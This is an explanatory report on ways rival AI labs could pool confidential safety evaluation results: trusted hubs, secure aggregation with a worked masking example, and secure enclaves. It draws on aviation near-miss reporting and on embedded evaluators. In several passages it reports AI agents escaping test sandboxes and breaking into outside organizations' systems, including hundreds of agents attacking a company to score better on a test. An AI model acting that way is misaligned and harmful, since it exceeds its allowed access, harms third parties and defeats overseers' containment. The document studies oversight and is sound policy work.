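# Pooling confidential AI safety evaluation results: secure aggregation and trusted third parties

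## What labs would pool and what they want to keep secret

AI safety evaluations test what an AI model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon, how often it refuses dangerous requests, and whether it breaks out of the computer environment that confines it. The companies that develop the most advanced models ("labs") run many of these tests themselves or hire outside firms to run them, and they publish some of the results. Pooling combines results from several labs so that the labs or a government can learn something no single lab's results would show.

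Each lab also has reasons to hide its own results from rivals, the public and the courts. Most of the argument about pooling is therefore about who, or what, gets to read each lab's results before they are combined. The labs could give them to a third party they all trust. They could also use a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the total, or send their results to sealed hardware that computes on them without letting any person see them. Before this debate, in 2023, AI companies told the White House they would work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reproduces that pledge.

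Suppose six labs have each searched their own test records and found how often their models did something unauthorized, such as logging in to a stranger's server. No lab knows the other five labs' figures, so none can tell whether its own rate is unusual.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, about one in 23,500, a model had got into the real systems of outside organizations. The six runs made up three incidents. Anthropic couldn't say whether that rate was high, and it urged other labs to do similar reviews. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler remarked that two labs' disclosures in nine days "do not establish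 an industry pattern". Far more remains unpublished. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm.

The six labs could answer their question with two totals, the number of unauthorized actions and the number of runs. In an invented example, the labs together found 60 unauthorized actions in 600,000 runs, and one lab contributed 12 actions in 40,000 runs. By subtracting its own figures, that lab learns that the other five had 48 actions in 560,000 runs, without seeing any other lab's count. Its own rate is 3 per 10,000 and theirs is about 0.86, so its models misbehave three and a half times as often as the others' and it should find out why.

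The labs would first have to agree on what to count. After its July report, Anthropic found a fourth incident, bringing the number of affected runs to seven. It also widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts of all kinds. Seven in 481 million is about 2,900 times lower than the earlier rate of six in 141,006, though both rates describe the same lab and nearly the same failures.

### Four kinds of result

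The easiest thing to pool is a single number, such as the share of a test's questions that a model answers correctly. Pooling it takes only addition and one division. A lab can use the average to see whether its model stands out and whether the test has become too easy to tell models apart. Labs would also need to send the number of questions, because a score alone doesn't show how precise it is. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87% may not be better.

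Labs already publish some numbers of this kind. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one adversarial experiment. Mills notes that the task had no solution inside the environment. Labs guard the scores of unreleased models more closely, because rivals can tell from them how far along a lab is. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, together with anything an outside tester creates by using them.

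Yes/no findings are even simpler data, but they are more sensitive. Labs' safety policies name danger thresholds, such as a level of cyberattack skill above which a lab must add safeguards. Each lab would contribute a 1 or a 0, and the sum would be the number of labs whose models have crossed the threshold. A lab still below it could take a sum of two as a warning to get its safeguards ready. For a lab that has crossed, a "yes" reveals how strong its best model is and that it has taken on new duties. Labs' existing promises to disclose a crossing are loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which says the company will "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model past the threshold poses an "unmitigated and material risk", and gives the wording half marks because it is vague. Under that wording, a lab that has crossed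 the threshold but trusts its own safeguards has not promised to tell anyone.

Labs could pool incident counts as easily as scores if they all used the same categories, but at the moment they don't. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI complained that the field has no standards for when and how to report incidents. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that willing countries start with an incident reporting pilot that uses common categories and secure exchange. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he pointed to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Pooling would probably help most with near misses, because no law requires labs to report most of them and each lab sees only its own.

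A count of incidents mainly reveals a lab's legal exposure. An "unauthorized action" may be a break-in at another company. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 US states demanded that evidence be kept, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A lab's lawyers will notice that investigators could use a tally of incidents to decide what to ask about. This may be why labs voluntarily disclose incidents in small batches. OpenAI had described six instances of worrying behavior when it promised in September to report more, according to Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026).

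The last kind consists of transcripts of what a model did, working jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and the test questions themselves. Transcripts are the hardest results to pool because they can't be added up, so a person or program has to read them. They are also the most valuable, because they show causes. All of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside firm, Irregular, which had left internet access open by mistake. Digital Trends' *Once again, OpenAI and Anthropic AI models are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had a separate break-in from the same kind of error at the same firm. Comparing the two labs' totals would not have revealed this connection, but comparing their transcripts might have, and perhaps sooner.

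Sharing a transcript also discloses information the recipient doesn't need. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the bundling problem and compares it to showing a barman a driver's licence, which discloses height and eye colour when he only needs to know the holder's age. A transcript of a break-in may name the victim, and Anthropic held back most of its transcripts for that reason. It may also show how the lab's safeguards work, which helps attackers and competitors. A collection of jailbreaks shows readers how to misuse models. Test questions lose their value once a lab trains a model on them, even by accident, and they often belong to the outside evaluator, so the lab may have no right to pool them.

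### Whom a lab is hiding from

Calling a result "confidential" means little without saying who shouldn't see it. A lab might have five parties in mind, and how much it worries about each will depend on the result.

Labs most obviously want to keep secrets from rival labs, which would like to know how capable an unreleased model is and how its maker trained it. Safety cooperation can involve sharing similar information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that such cooperation may require labs to exchange technical data and access to unreleased models, which also raises doubts under competition law.

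The intermediary and its staff could also misuse the results, because once a lab has handed over a readable file, nothing technical stops them from copying it or passing it on. An overseer appointed to prevent such abuse becomes another party that knows everything, which Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem.

A single archive holding six labs' test questions would be an attractive target for human intruders and for AI agents. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company to do better on a test.

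Some evaluation results are already public, and more may follow. In November 2026 France announced a joint text, signed by companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, that would put non-sensitive results in a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports no timetable or sanctions, and the signatories have yet to decide which results count as non-sensitive.

Governments are a difficult audience because a lab may want them to see one result but not another. ISED sorts audiences into the public, "trusted actors" and developers, and counts governments as trusted actors. A lab under investigation by an attorney general would classify them differently. A confidentiality agreement offers little protection here. OpenAI's published terms, for example, let a recipient disclose what a law or court order requires, provided the recipient tries to limit the disclosure and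 lets the other party take part in the proceeding.

### Three designs

A trusted hub is a third party that receives the labs' results in readable form and decides, under agreed rules, what to pass on. It can handle every kind of result, including transcripts. The closest existing equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have an information-sharing agreement, though *AI Integrity* (2026) criticizes the arrangement for lacking government participation and legal protection.

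Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol in which each lab hides its number before sending it, either by adding random masks or by splitting it into shares that are meaningless on their own. When the protocol adds everything up, the masks cancel or the shares combine, revealing only the sum. It suits scores, yes/no findings and counts.

Sealed hardware means a secure enclave, an area of a processor whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Before sending encrypted results to the enclave, the labs check a signed statement from the hardware (an attestation) that identifies the program it is running. Besides adding up results, that program could in principle search transcripts for a shared cause and report only the finding.

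All three designs control who sees the inputs. Bluemke and colleagues distinguish this input privacy from output privacy, which limits what people can infer from the published answer. Even if a computation keeps every input secret, the published total can reveal information about individual contributors. The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise to the published figure so that it reveals little about any one of them.

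### Curious participants, cheats and collusion

Whether a design is safe depends on how badly its participants might behave. Cryptographers distinguish two types. A semi-honest participant follows every step of the protocol but tries to learn all it can from what it receives. A malicious participant may do anything, including sending malformed messages, impersonating someone, or deliberately quitting partway through. Protecting against malicious participants takes considerably more computing and more messages than protecting against semi-honest ones.

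Lying about one's own number fits neither sort neatly. Secure aggregation is a form of multi-party computation, in which parties holding secret inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ jointly compute some function *f* of them. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) states two requirements: the computation must not reveal the inputs, and the output must really be *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Neither requires the inputs to be true. A lab that had 30 incidents and enters 3 can still follow the protocol exactly, and the protocol will correctly add the 3 to the total. Labs are probably more likely to lie this way than to sabotage a joint safety project, because sabotage would be embarrassing and gain them little, while slightly misreporting a number is easy to excuse.

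Participants collude when they combine what they know to work out another participant's input. If five of the six labs share their counts, they can subtract their sum from the published total to get the sixth lab's exact count. No hub, protocol or chip can prevent this if the total is exact, because the five labs need only the total and their own counts. But the design can affect how well smaller groups of colluders do. With a hub, one hub employee and one rival lab are enough to work out another lab's count. A cryptographic protocol normally has a stated threshold, the number of participants who can pool their knowledge before the disguises fail. Its designers can raise that threshold by making the protocol slower or less tolerant of dropouts.

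### Confidential testing is a different problem

Much of the writing on privacy technology for AI safety is about letting an outsider test one lab's model while both sides keep their secrets, rather than about pooling results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a model owner with things it wants to keep private and an evaluator with things it needs to know. In their definition, there is a privacy problem where these overlap, and the problem is mutual if the owner also needs something that the evaluator wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the owner would rather not share, while hiding its test questions from an owner who could train on them.

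*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of one solution by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined. They put a model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, which issued certificates that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The evaluation took under two hours. The model (the very old GPT-2) and the questions were already public, so the trial tested the procedure without putting any real secret at risk. It produced one result about one model, whereas pooling starts when several labs already have results. Pooling requires no access to anyone's model, and the labs' secrets are all of the same kind. The trial is therefore some evidence that the hardware works, but little evidence that six rivals can share a total safely.

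The same confusion could arise over the White House accord on AI that six companies signed in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to announce controls on models that access systems in unexpected ways. If each company hired a different auditor, the companies would know no more about one another than before, and confidentiality terms like OpenAI's would stop the auditors from comparing findings.

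An evaluator that tests several labs' models ends up with a small pool of results of its own. AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 122 runs of models from two labs. According to Digital Trends, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. How bad that looks for Anthropic depends on how many of the runs each model had. AISI produced the figures itself, so it didn't have to trust either lab's reporting. Any method of pooling finished results would require that trust. But 122 runs is very few compared with the hundreds of thousands that labs conduct internally, and only the labs can contribute those results.

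## The case for a trusted hub

No pooling method can force a lab to contribute honest results, but a person who reads the records behind a result might notice that something is wrong with it. That is the best reason for labs to give their results to a trusted hub instead of a protocol that can only add them up.

An investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives an idea of what outsiders can learn by reading a lab's records. OpenAI let researchers from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, investigate what its agents had done. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They found gaps in the data and told OpenAI, which supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If a lab counted incidents from records with similar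 gaps, its count would be too low even if nobody lied, and a secure aggregation protocol would still add it to the total.

A hub employee who reads the labs' entries can also ask what a number means. Anthropic's six affected test runs made up three incidents, so two labs with identical histories might report 6 and 3. The employee can call both labs and settle on one way of counting. Yes/no findings leave even more room for judgment. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report, and METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a protocol that sums yes/no findings, a lab's "no" counts as 0, and no outsider sees the evidence that might have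 changed it to a 1.

The most useful thing a hub can find is probably a shared cause, like Irregular's mistake with internet access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to coverage that adds Meta to the labs affected. Suppose one lab has 12 incidents and another has 9, and a reader at the hub discovers that 5 of the first lab's and 6 of the second's took place in environments that one contractor had set up wrongly. The labs could not learn this from the total of 21 alone. A call to that contractor might prevent about half of such incidents in future.

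A hub can also give each party different information, whereas a protocol that outputs a sum gives everyone the same number. The hub can warn the company whose server a model entered, tell the contractor what to fix, and describe the pattern to the other labs without saying where it came from.

These advantages shrink as the number of records grows. Two organizations needed six days on site to examine one attack, while Anthropic's wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. No staff could read more than a small fraction of those, so someone has to choose which ones, and if the labs choose, the hub has to trust them again. Reading therefore works best on a few serious cases and is poorly suited to surveying all the records.

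### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the safety of their most advanced models. The Forum's May brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), names six companies in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, is not among them, though it signed the White House accord in September.

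The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards or make it malfunction, such as jailbreaks or tampered training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who might be behind them and the technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

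Jailbreaks and findings that a model has crossed a danger threshold fit the agreement well. Incidents of the kind Irregular's mistake caused fit less well, because a contractor who forgets to cut off internet access hasn't exactly created a flaw in a model or attacked one. A lab that wanted to share such an incident would probably have to report it under model autonomy.

Members may use the information they receive for nine purposes. They may use it to improve their threat detection, safeguards, monitoring, evaluations and incident response plans, to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems, to do safety research, and to write internal safety policies. They may also use it in the safety-specific parts of model development, such as generating synthetic training data that closes a known gap.

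These limits restrict what a company does with a secret after it has learned it. The Forum's members both contribute and receive information, unlike in a hub that reads everything and withholds the raw material from the labs. An engineer who reads that a rival's unreleased model can find a certain kind of software flaw is allowed to use that fact only for safety, but she can't forget how far along the rival is. Labs would presumably share jailbreaks more freely than capability findings. The examples in the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, fit that guess. The Forum says members have shared information in all three categories, but its specific examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

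The Forum also built what it calls legal and technical architecture, meant to protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law. Neither document describes it in any detail, so an outsider can't learn from them whether Forum staff read the material, whether they remove the contributor's name before passing it on, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules on use. A lab's lawyers would ask about these details first, and the six members presumably know the answers.

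In May the Forum called its first-year results promising and claimed that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and had helped it develop resources against misuse. The Forum has published who takes part, what the categories are and which uses the agreement permits, so outsiders can check those. They can also check whether it delivers the guidance and test datasets it promised in February, on prompts that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. But they can't check the improvements, because the Forum gives no count of items shared and no case in which one lab found a problem and another fixed it. One such case, old enough to publish safely, would be better evidence than anything in the brief.

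The agreement has expanded slowly. In February the Forum intended to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, and in May it was still working on the plan. The May brief is the latest item in the news list on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. The July break-ins would have been a good test of the arrangement, since OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to it, but Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI had gone public. The two may have already exchanged warnings through the Forum, but neither has mentioned doing so.

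### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

The Forum warns in its brief that organizations will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or triggers a legal duty to report. US aviation faced this problem fifty years ago.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

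The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a program in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the FAA could suspend their licences for mistakes they admitted. So in 1976 the FAA had NASA collect the reports instead, since NASA does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA reads the reports.

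NASA removes identities only after it finishes asking questions. Pilots write their name and phone number on a section of the form so an analyst can call if the account is unclear. NASA then returns that section to the pilot and strips out other identifying details before putting the report in its database. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, though it can't order them to act. The design keeps the main advantage of a hub, that a person can ask what happened, and removes the sensitive part of the record soon afterwards.

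Pilots also get limited immunity. Federal regulations forbid the FAA to use the reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which the program excludes. If the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid the penalty, though the FAA can still record the violation. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report, which probably encourages them more than assurances about confidentiality do.

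AI labs could copy the neutral host quite easily, but the rest of the system is harder to copy. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, so a report without a name could have come from almost anyone, whereas a report from one of six labs may be recognizable from the incident itself. A pilot can fill in the form alone, but a lab's disclosure goes through its lawyers. A hub also can't grant immunity, because only a government can promise not to use a report against the person who made it.

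### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The aviation system is the stated inspiration for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed hub for AI incidents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft plan in August. Its drafters belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Nvidia and Hugging Face. The exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify the organizations affected, look for recurring failures, and publish fixes such as reusable tests and detection rules. No single company or part of the industry would control its findings.

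Unlike the Forum's published terms, the plan sets deadlines. Channel Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data and four business days to report an incident to the exchange. Within 30 days they would publish a preliminary account, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.

That last deadline departs from the aviation model and could scare off labs. NASA never asks pilots to publish anything, but a lab in SAFE would have to publish within a month, while regulators may still be deciding whether to investigate. The exception for legal constraints is broad enough that a cautious lawyer could invoke it nearly every time. NASA's program also excludes accidents, although the Linux Foundation describes it as a response to them. Its founders separated near misses, which people will discuss if they feel safe, from accidents,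 where somebody has to establish blame, whereas SAFE would take reports of both.

The exchange's larger problem is that the Open Secure AI Alliance's more than 100 members do not include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models carried out the break-ins that prompted the proposal. Without them, the exchange would get reports mostly from victims and from companies that use AI agents. Those reports could still be valuable, because Hugging Face knew things about the July attack that OpenAI didn't. The plan was a draft open for comment in August, and there is no sign that the exchange had begun taking reports by December 2026.

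### Evaluators that see several labs

An outside evaluator can become a hub by working for more than one lab. METR has gone furthest in this direction. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each lab. The labs then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR combined what they approved with its own tests and public sources in one public report on whether AI agents inside the labs could start operating without permission.

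Four rival labs have already given one third party confidential safety information in readable form, and the third party produced a joint finding. This is stronger evidence that a hub can work than anything the Forum has published. The labs had no right to approve the final report and saw a draft only a week before publication.

METR openly acknowledged the drawbacks of this arrangement. Any lab could withdraw without public disclosure at any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers know that four labs finished but can't tell whether a fifth began. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither central nor easy to defend, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A lab that joins a pool to find out whether its failure rate is unusual wants that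 comparison, though a hub could make it in the private reports.

Government institutes have played a similar role for longer. In 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they compared it with two OpenAI models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of its o3 model to both institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. By 2026 the UK institute was counting unauthorized actions across models from two labs. Like NASA, it doesn't regulate the companies it works with, and it doesn't need their money. But it does need their permission, and a lab that fears prosecutors may not be reassured that the institute is a separate part of the government.

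### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI soon agreed to do the same. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a reason that would also support a hub. Anthropic wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish information that would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows that information to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions.

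Six METR employees were working at Anthropic by mid-October, with company hardware, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticize publicly. The top tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, started in the lowest tier.

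In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. According to ITPro, Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models while they train. OpenAI says evaluators can get source code, training data and unreleased versions of models when their work requires it.

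METR thus has agreements to read confidential material at both companies. That seems ideal for pooling, but the labs' precautions against leaks also prevent METR from comparing what it reads. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the embedded team works behind a wall within METR, so that even colleagues with other Anthropic projects can't see its work. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because evaluators may also work for other companies. The labs have discussed going further, and one measure Reuters lists would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

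Such walls make sense if the purpose is to inspect one company thoroughly. But an evaluator who may not take a finding from Anthropic to OpenAI can't notice that both have the same faulty contractor. Labs that want a hub would have to say in the contract which kinds of finding can be shared between labs. Contractor errors and jailbreaks seem the obvious ones to share, since neither reveals much about how a lab trains its models.

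### Who controls what evaluators publish

Amodei had promised that outside evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication and wanted strict editorial control as late as October 5. The labs feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was to have lab employees watch them work. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

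Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports until they have built a working relationship. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

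Both replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic conceded that it approves what new evaluators publish, and a right to redact can give a lab considerable control when the lab decides what is confidential. OpenAI had also demanded more a few months earlier. METR (2026) stated in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post. The terms seem to have improved since then. One of Reuters' sources noticed a change in Anthropic's position by October 8, and a week later the company announced that it couldn't veto METR's findings.

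A METR report in November showed how much evidence a company can remove when it has a right to redact. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data and staff interviews, in a project separate from the embedded team's work. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's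 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it creates a problem for pooling. Anthropic redacted information to keep it from other AI developers, the same developers a pool is supposed to inform. A hub would remove part of this conflict because it wouldn't need to publish its evidence. But it would still have to negotiate over every finding it wanted to pass from one lab to the others, and those labs would have to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

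### Labs that test each other

Two labs can also test each other's models directly, without a hub. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their results that August. Each found something the other might not have looked for. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more errors.

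In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed making their practice of testing each other's models legally binding. Under the proposed terms described in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), each lab would access the other's commercial models through the interface that paying customers use, and neither would keep the other's data.

It isn't clear what became of the talks. On September 22, Rai described them as ongoing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had quietly dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. Both accounts followed the original story, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, which dates the near-agreement to before the year's cyber incidents. That wording fits a stalled deal better than one about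 to close. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI said in September that it was working on safety with both of its main competitors. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced a signed agreement by December.

Even a signed pact would have pooled little secret information, because it covered models that anyone could already buy access to and left out unreleased models and each lab's records of its own failures. The promise to delete data would have protected both sides from misuse, but it would also have made it harder to recheck a surprising result later. Still, a rival is a motivated tester who knows the technology and has no wish to flatter, and few hubs will have staff who can match that.

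### What a hub costs

An archive of six labs' secrets is a tempting target, but a hub can reduce the danger by storing less. NASA does this when it sends back the identifying part of a report. Storing less is difficult with jailbreaks, because the sensitive part is also the useful part. A court might also order the hub to hand over whatever it does store.

The hub's staff are a risk too, even if they are all honest. By one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, there are only a few dozen evaluation organizations in the world, and people with the right expertise tend to have worked with the labs or to know people who do. METR has disclosed that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab employees, and that some staff on one project had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. An evaluator who later joins a lab brings what she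 has read about its competitors.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a waiting period for anyone who moves between auditing and industry, in either direction. They would also let only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the lab's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to get such work, but the precedents are real. They are a little less reassuring than they look, though, because a financial auditor doesn't usually learn things that would help a client's competitor build a better product within months.

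A shared intermediary can also spread its own mistakes. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, was one of the outside firms to which OpenAI gave early access to o3. Labs presumably hired it because it was good at building cyber evaluations and had experience with their rivals. Because they shared the firm, its configuration error affected several of them. A hub that misjudges a danger could mislead all its members in the same way.

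The hub also depends on the labs. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it model access and free usage, and METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Other evaluators are closer to the companies. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

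Access can matter as much as money. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio said publicly that it got four, and that under a standard several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR and Redwood faced some of the same pressure when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings, but the risk of discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

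A hub funded by equal dues from six labs would depend less on any one of them than an evaluator depends on a single large client, but it would still close if enough labs left. NASA's program has lasted half a century partly because the government funds it and the people who report to it have something to lose by staying silent, and no AI hub yet has either advantage.

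## The case for secure aggregation

A trusted hub has to guard its archive, vet its staff and stay on good terms with the labs because it holds secrets that it can read. With secure aggregation, no intermediary holds such secrets. The labs send disguised numbers, and the disguises cancel when someone adds them up. Because the intermediary never has a lab's incident count, it can't leak the count or sell it to a rival, and its employees can't take it to their next job. An intruder who copied its files would get a list of random numbers.

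Secure aggregation also works with an intermediary that is neither expert nor especially trustworthy. The intermediary only has to add up disguised numbers on a computer, so even a rival lab could do it. A hub needs people who understand AI safety and have no ties to the labs, and there are few of them. Bluemke and colleagues warn that every overseer becomes another party who knows too much. They see a solution in techniques that let an auditor check a computation without learning anything except its result.

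Economists made much the same case for banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, pointed out that banks keep their methods as trade secrets because they can rarely patent them. Regulators therefore lacked industry-wide totals that might have warned them about the insurer AIG's enormous bets on other firms' debts. Abbe and his co-authors proposed that banks compute such totals among themselves, without a third party. They demonstrated the method on 24 years of published loan figures from Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, which they treated as secret.

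### Six random numbers

The protocol works for three or more participants. Suppose labs A, B, C and D had 3, 0, 7 and 2 incidents and want to know the total. They agree to calculate modulo 100, adding or subtracting 100 until every result is between 0 and 99.

Each pair of labs then privately agrees on a random number in that range, called a mask. The masks are 41 for A and B, 17 for A and C, 68 for A and D, 5 for B and C, 90 for B and D, and 33 for C and D. In each pair, the first-named lab adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it.

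| Lab | Secret count | Masks | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 41 + 17 + 68 | 29 |
| B | 0 | − 41 + 5 + 90 | 54 |
| C | 7 | − 17 − 5 + 33 | 18 |
| D | 2 | − 68 − 90 − 33 | 11 |

Anyone can now add up the four messages. They come to 112, which is 12 modulo 100, the true number of incidents. Every mask went in once with a plus and once with a minus, so they have all disappeared. (The labs must choose a modulus larger than any total they might reach, or 112 incidents would also come out as 12. Real systems calculate with numbers many digits long.)

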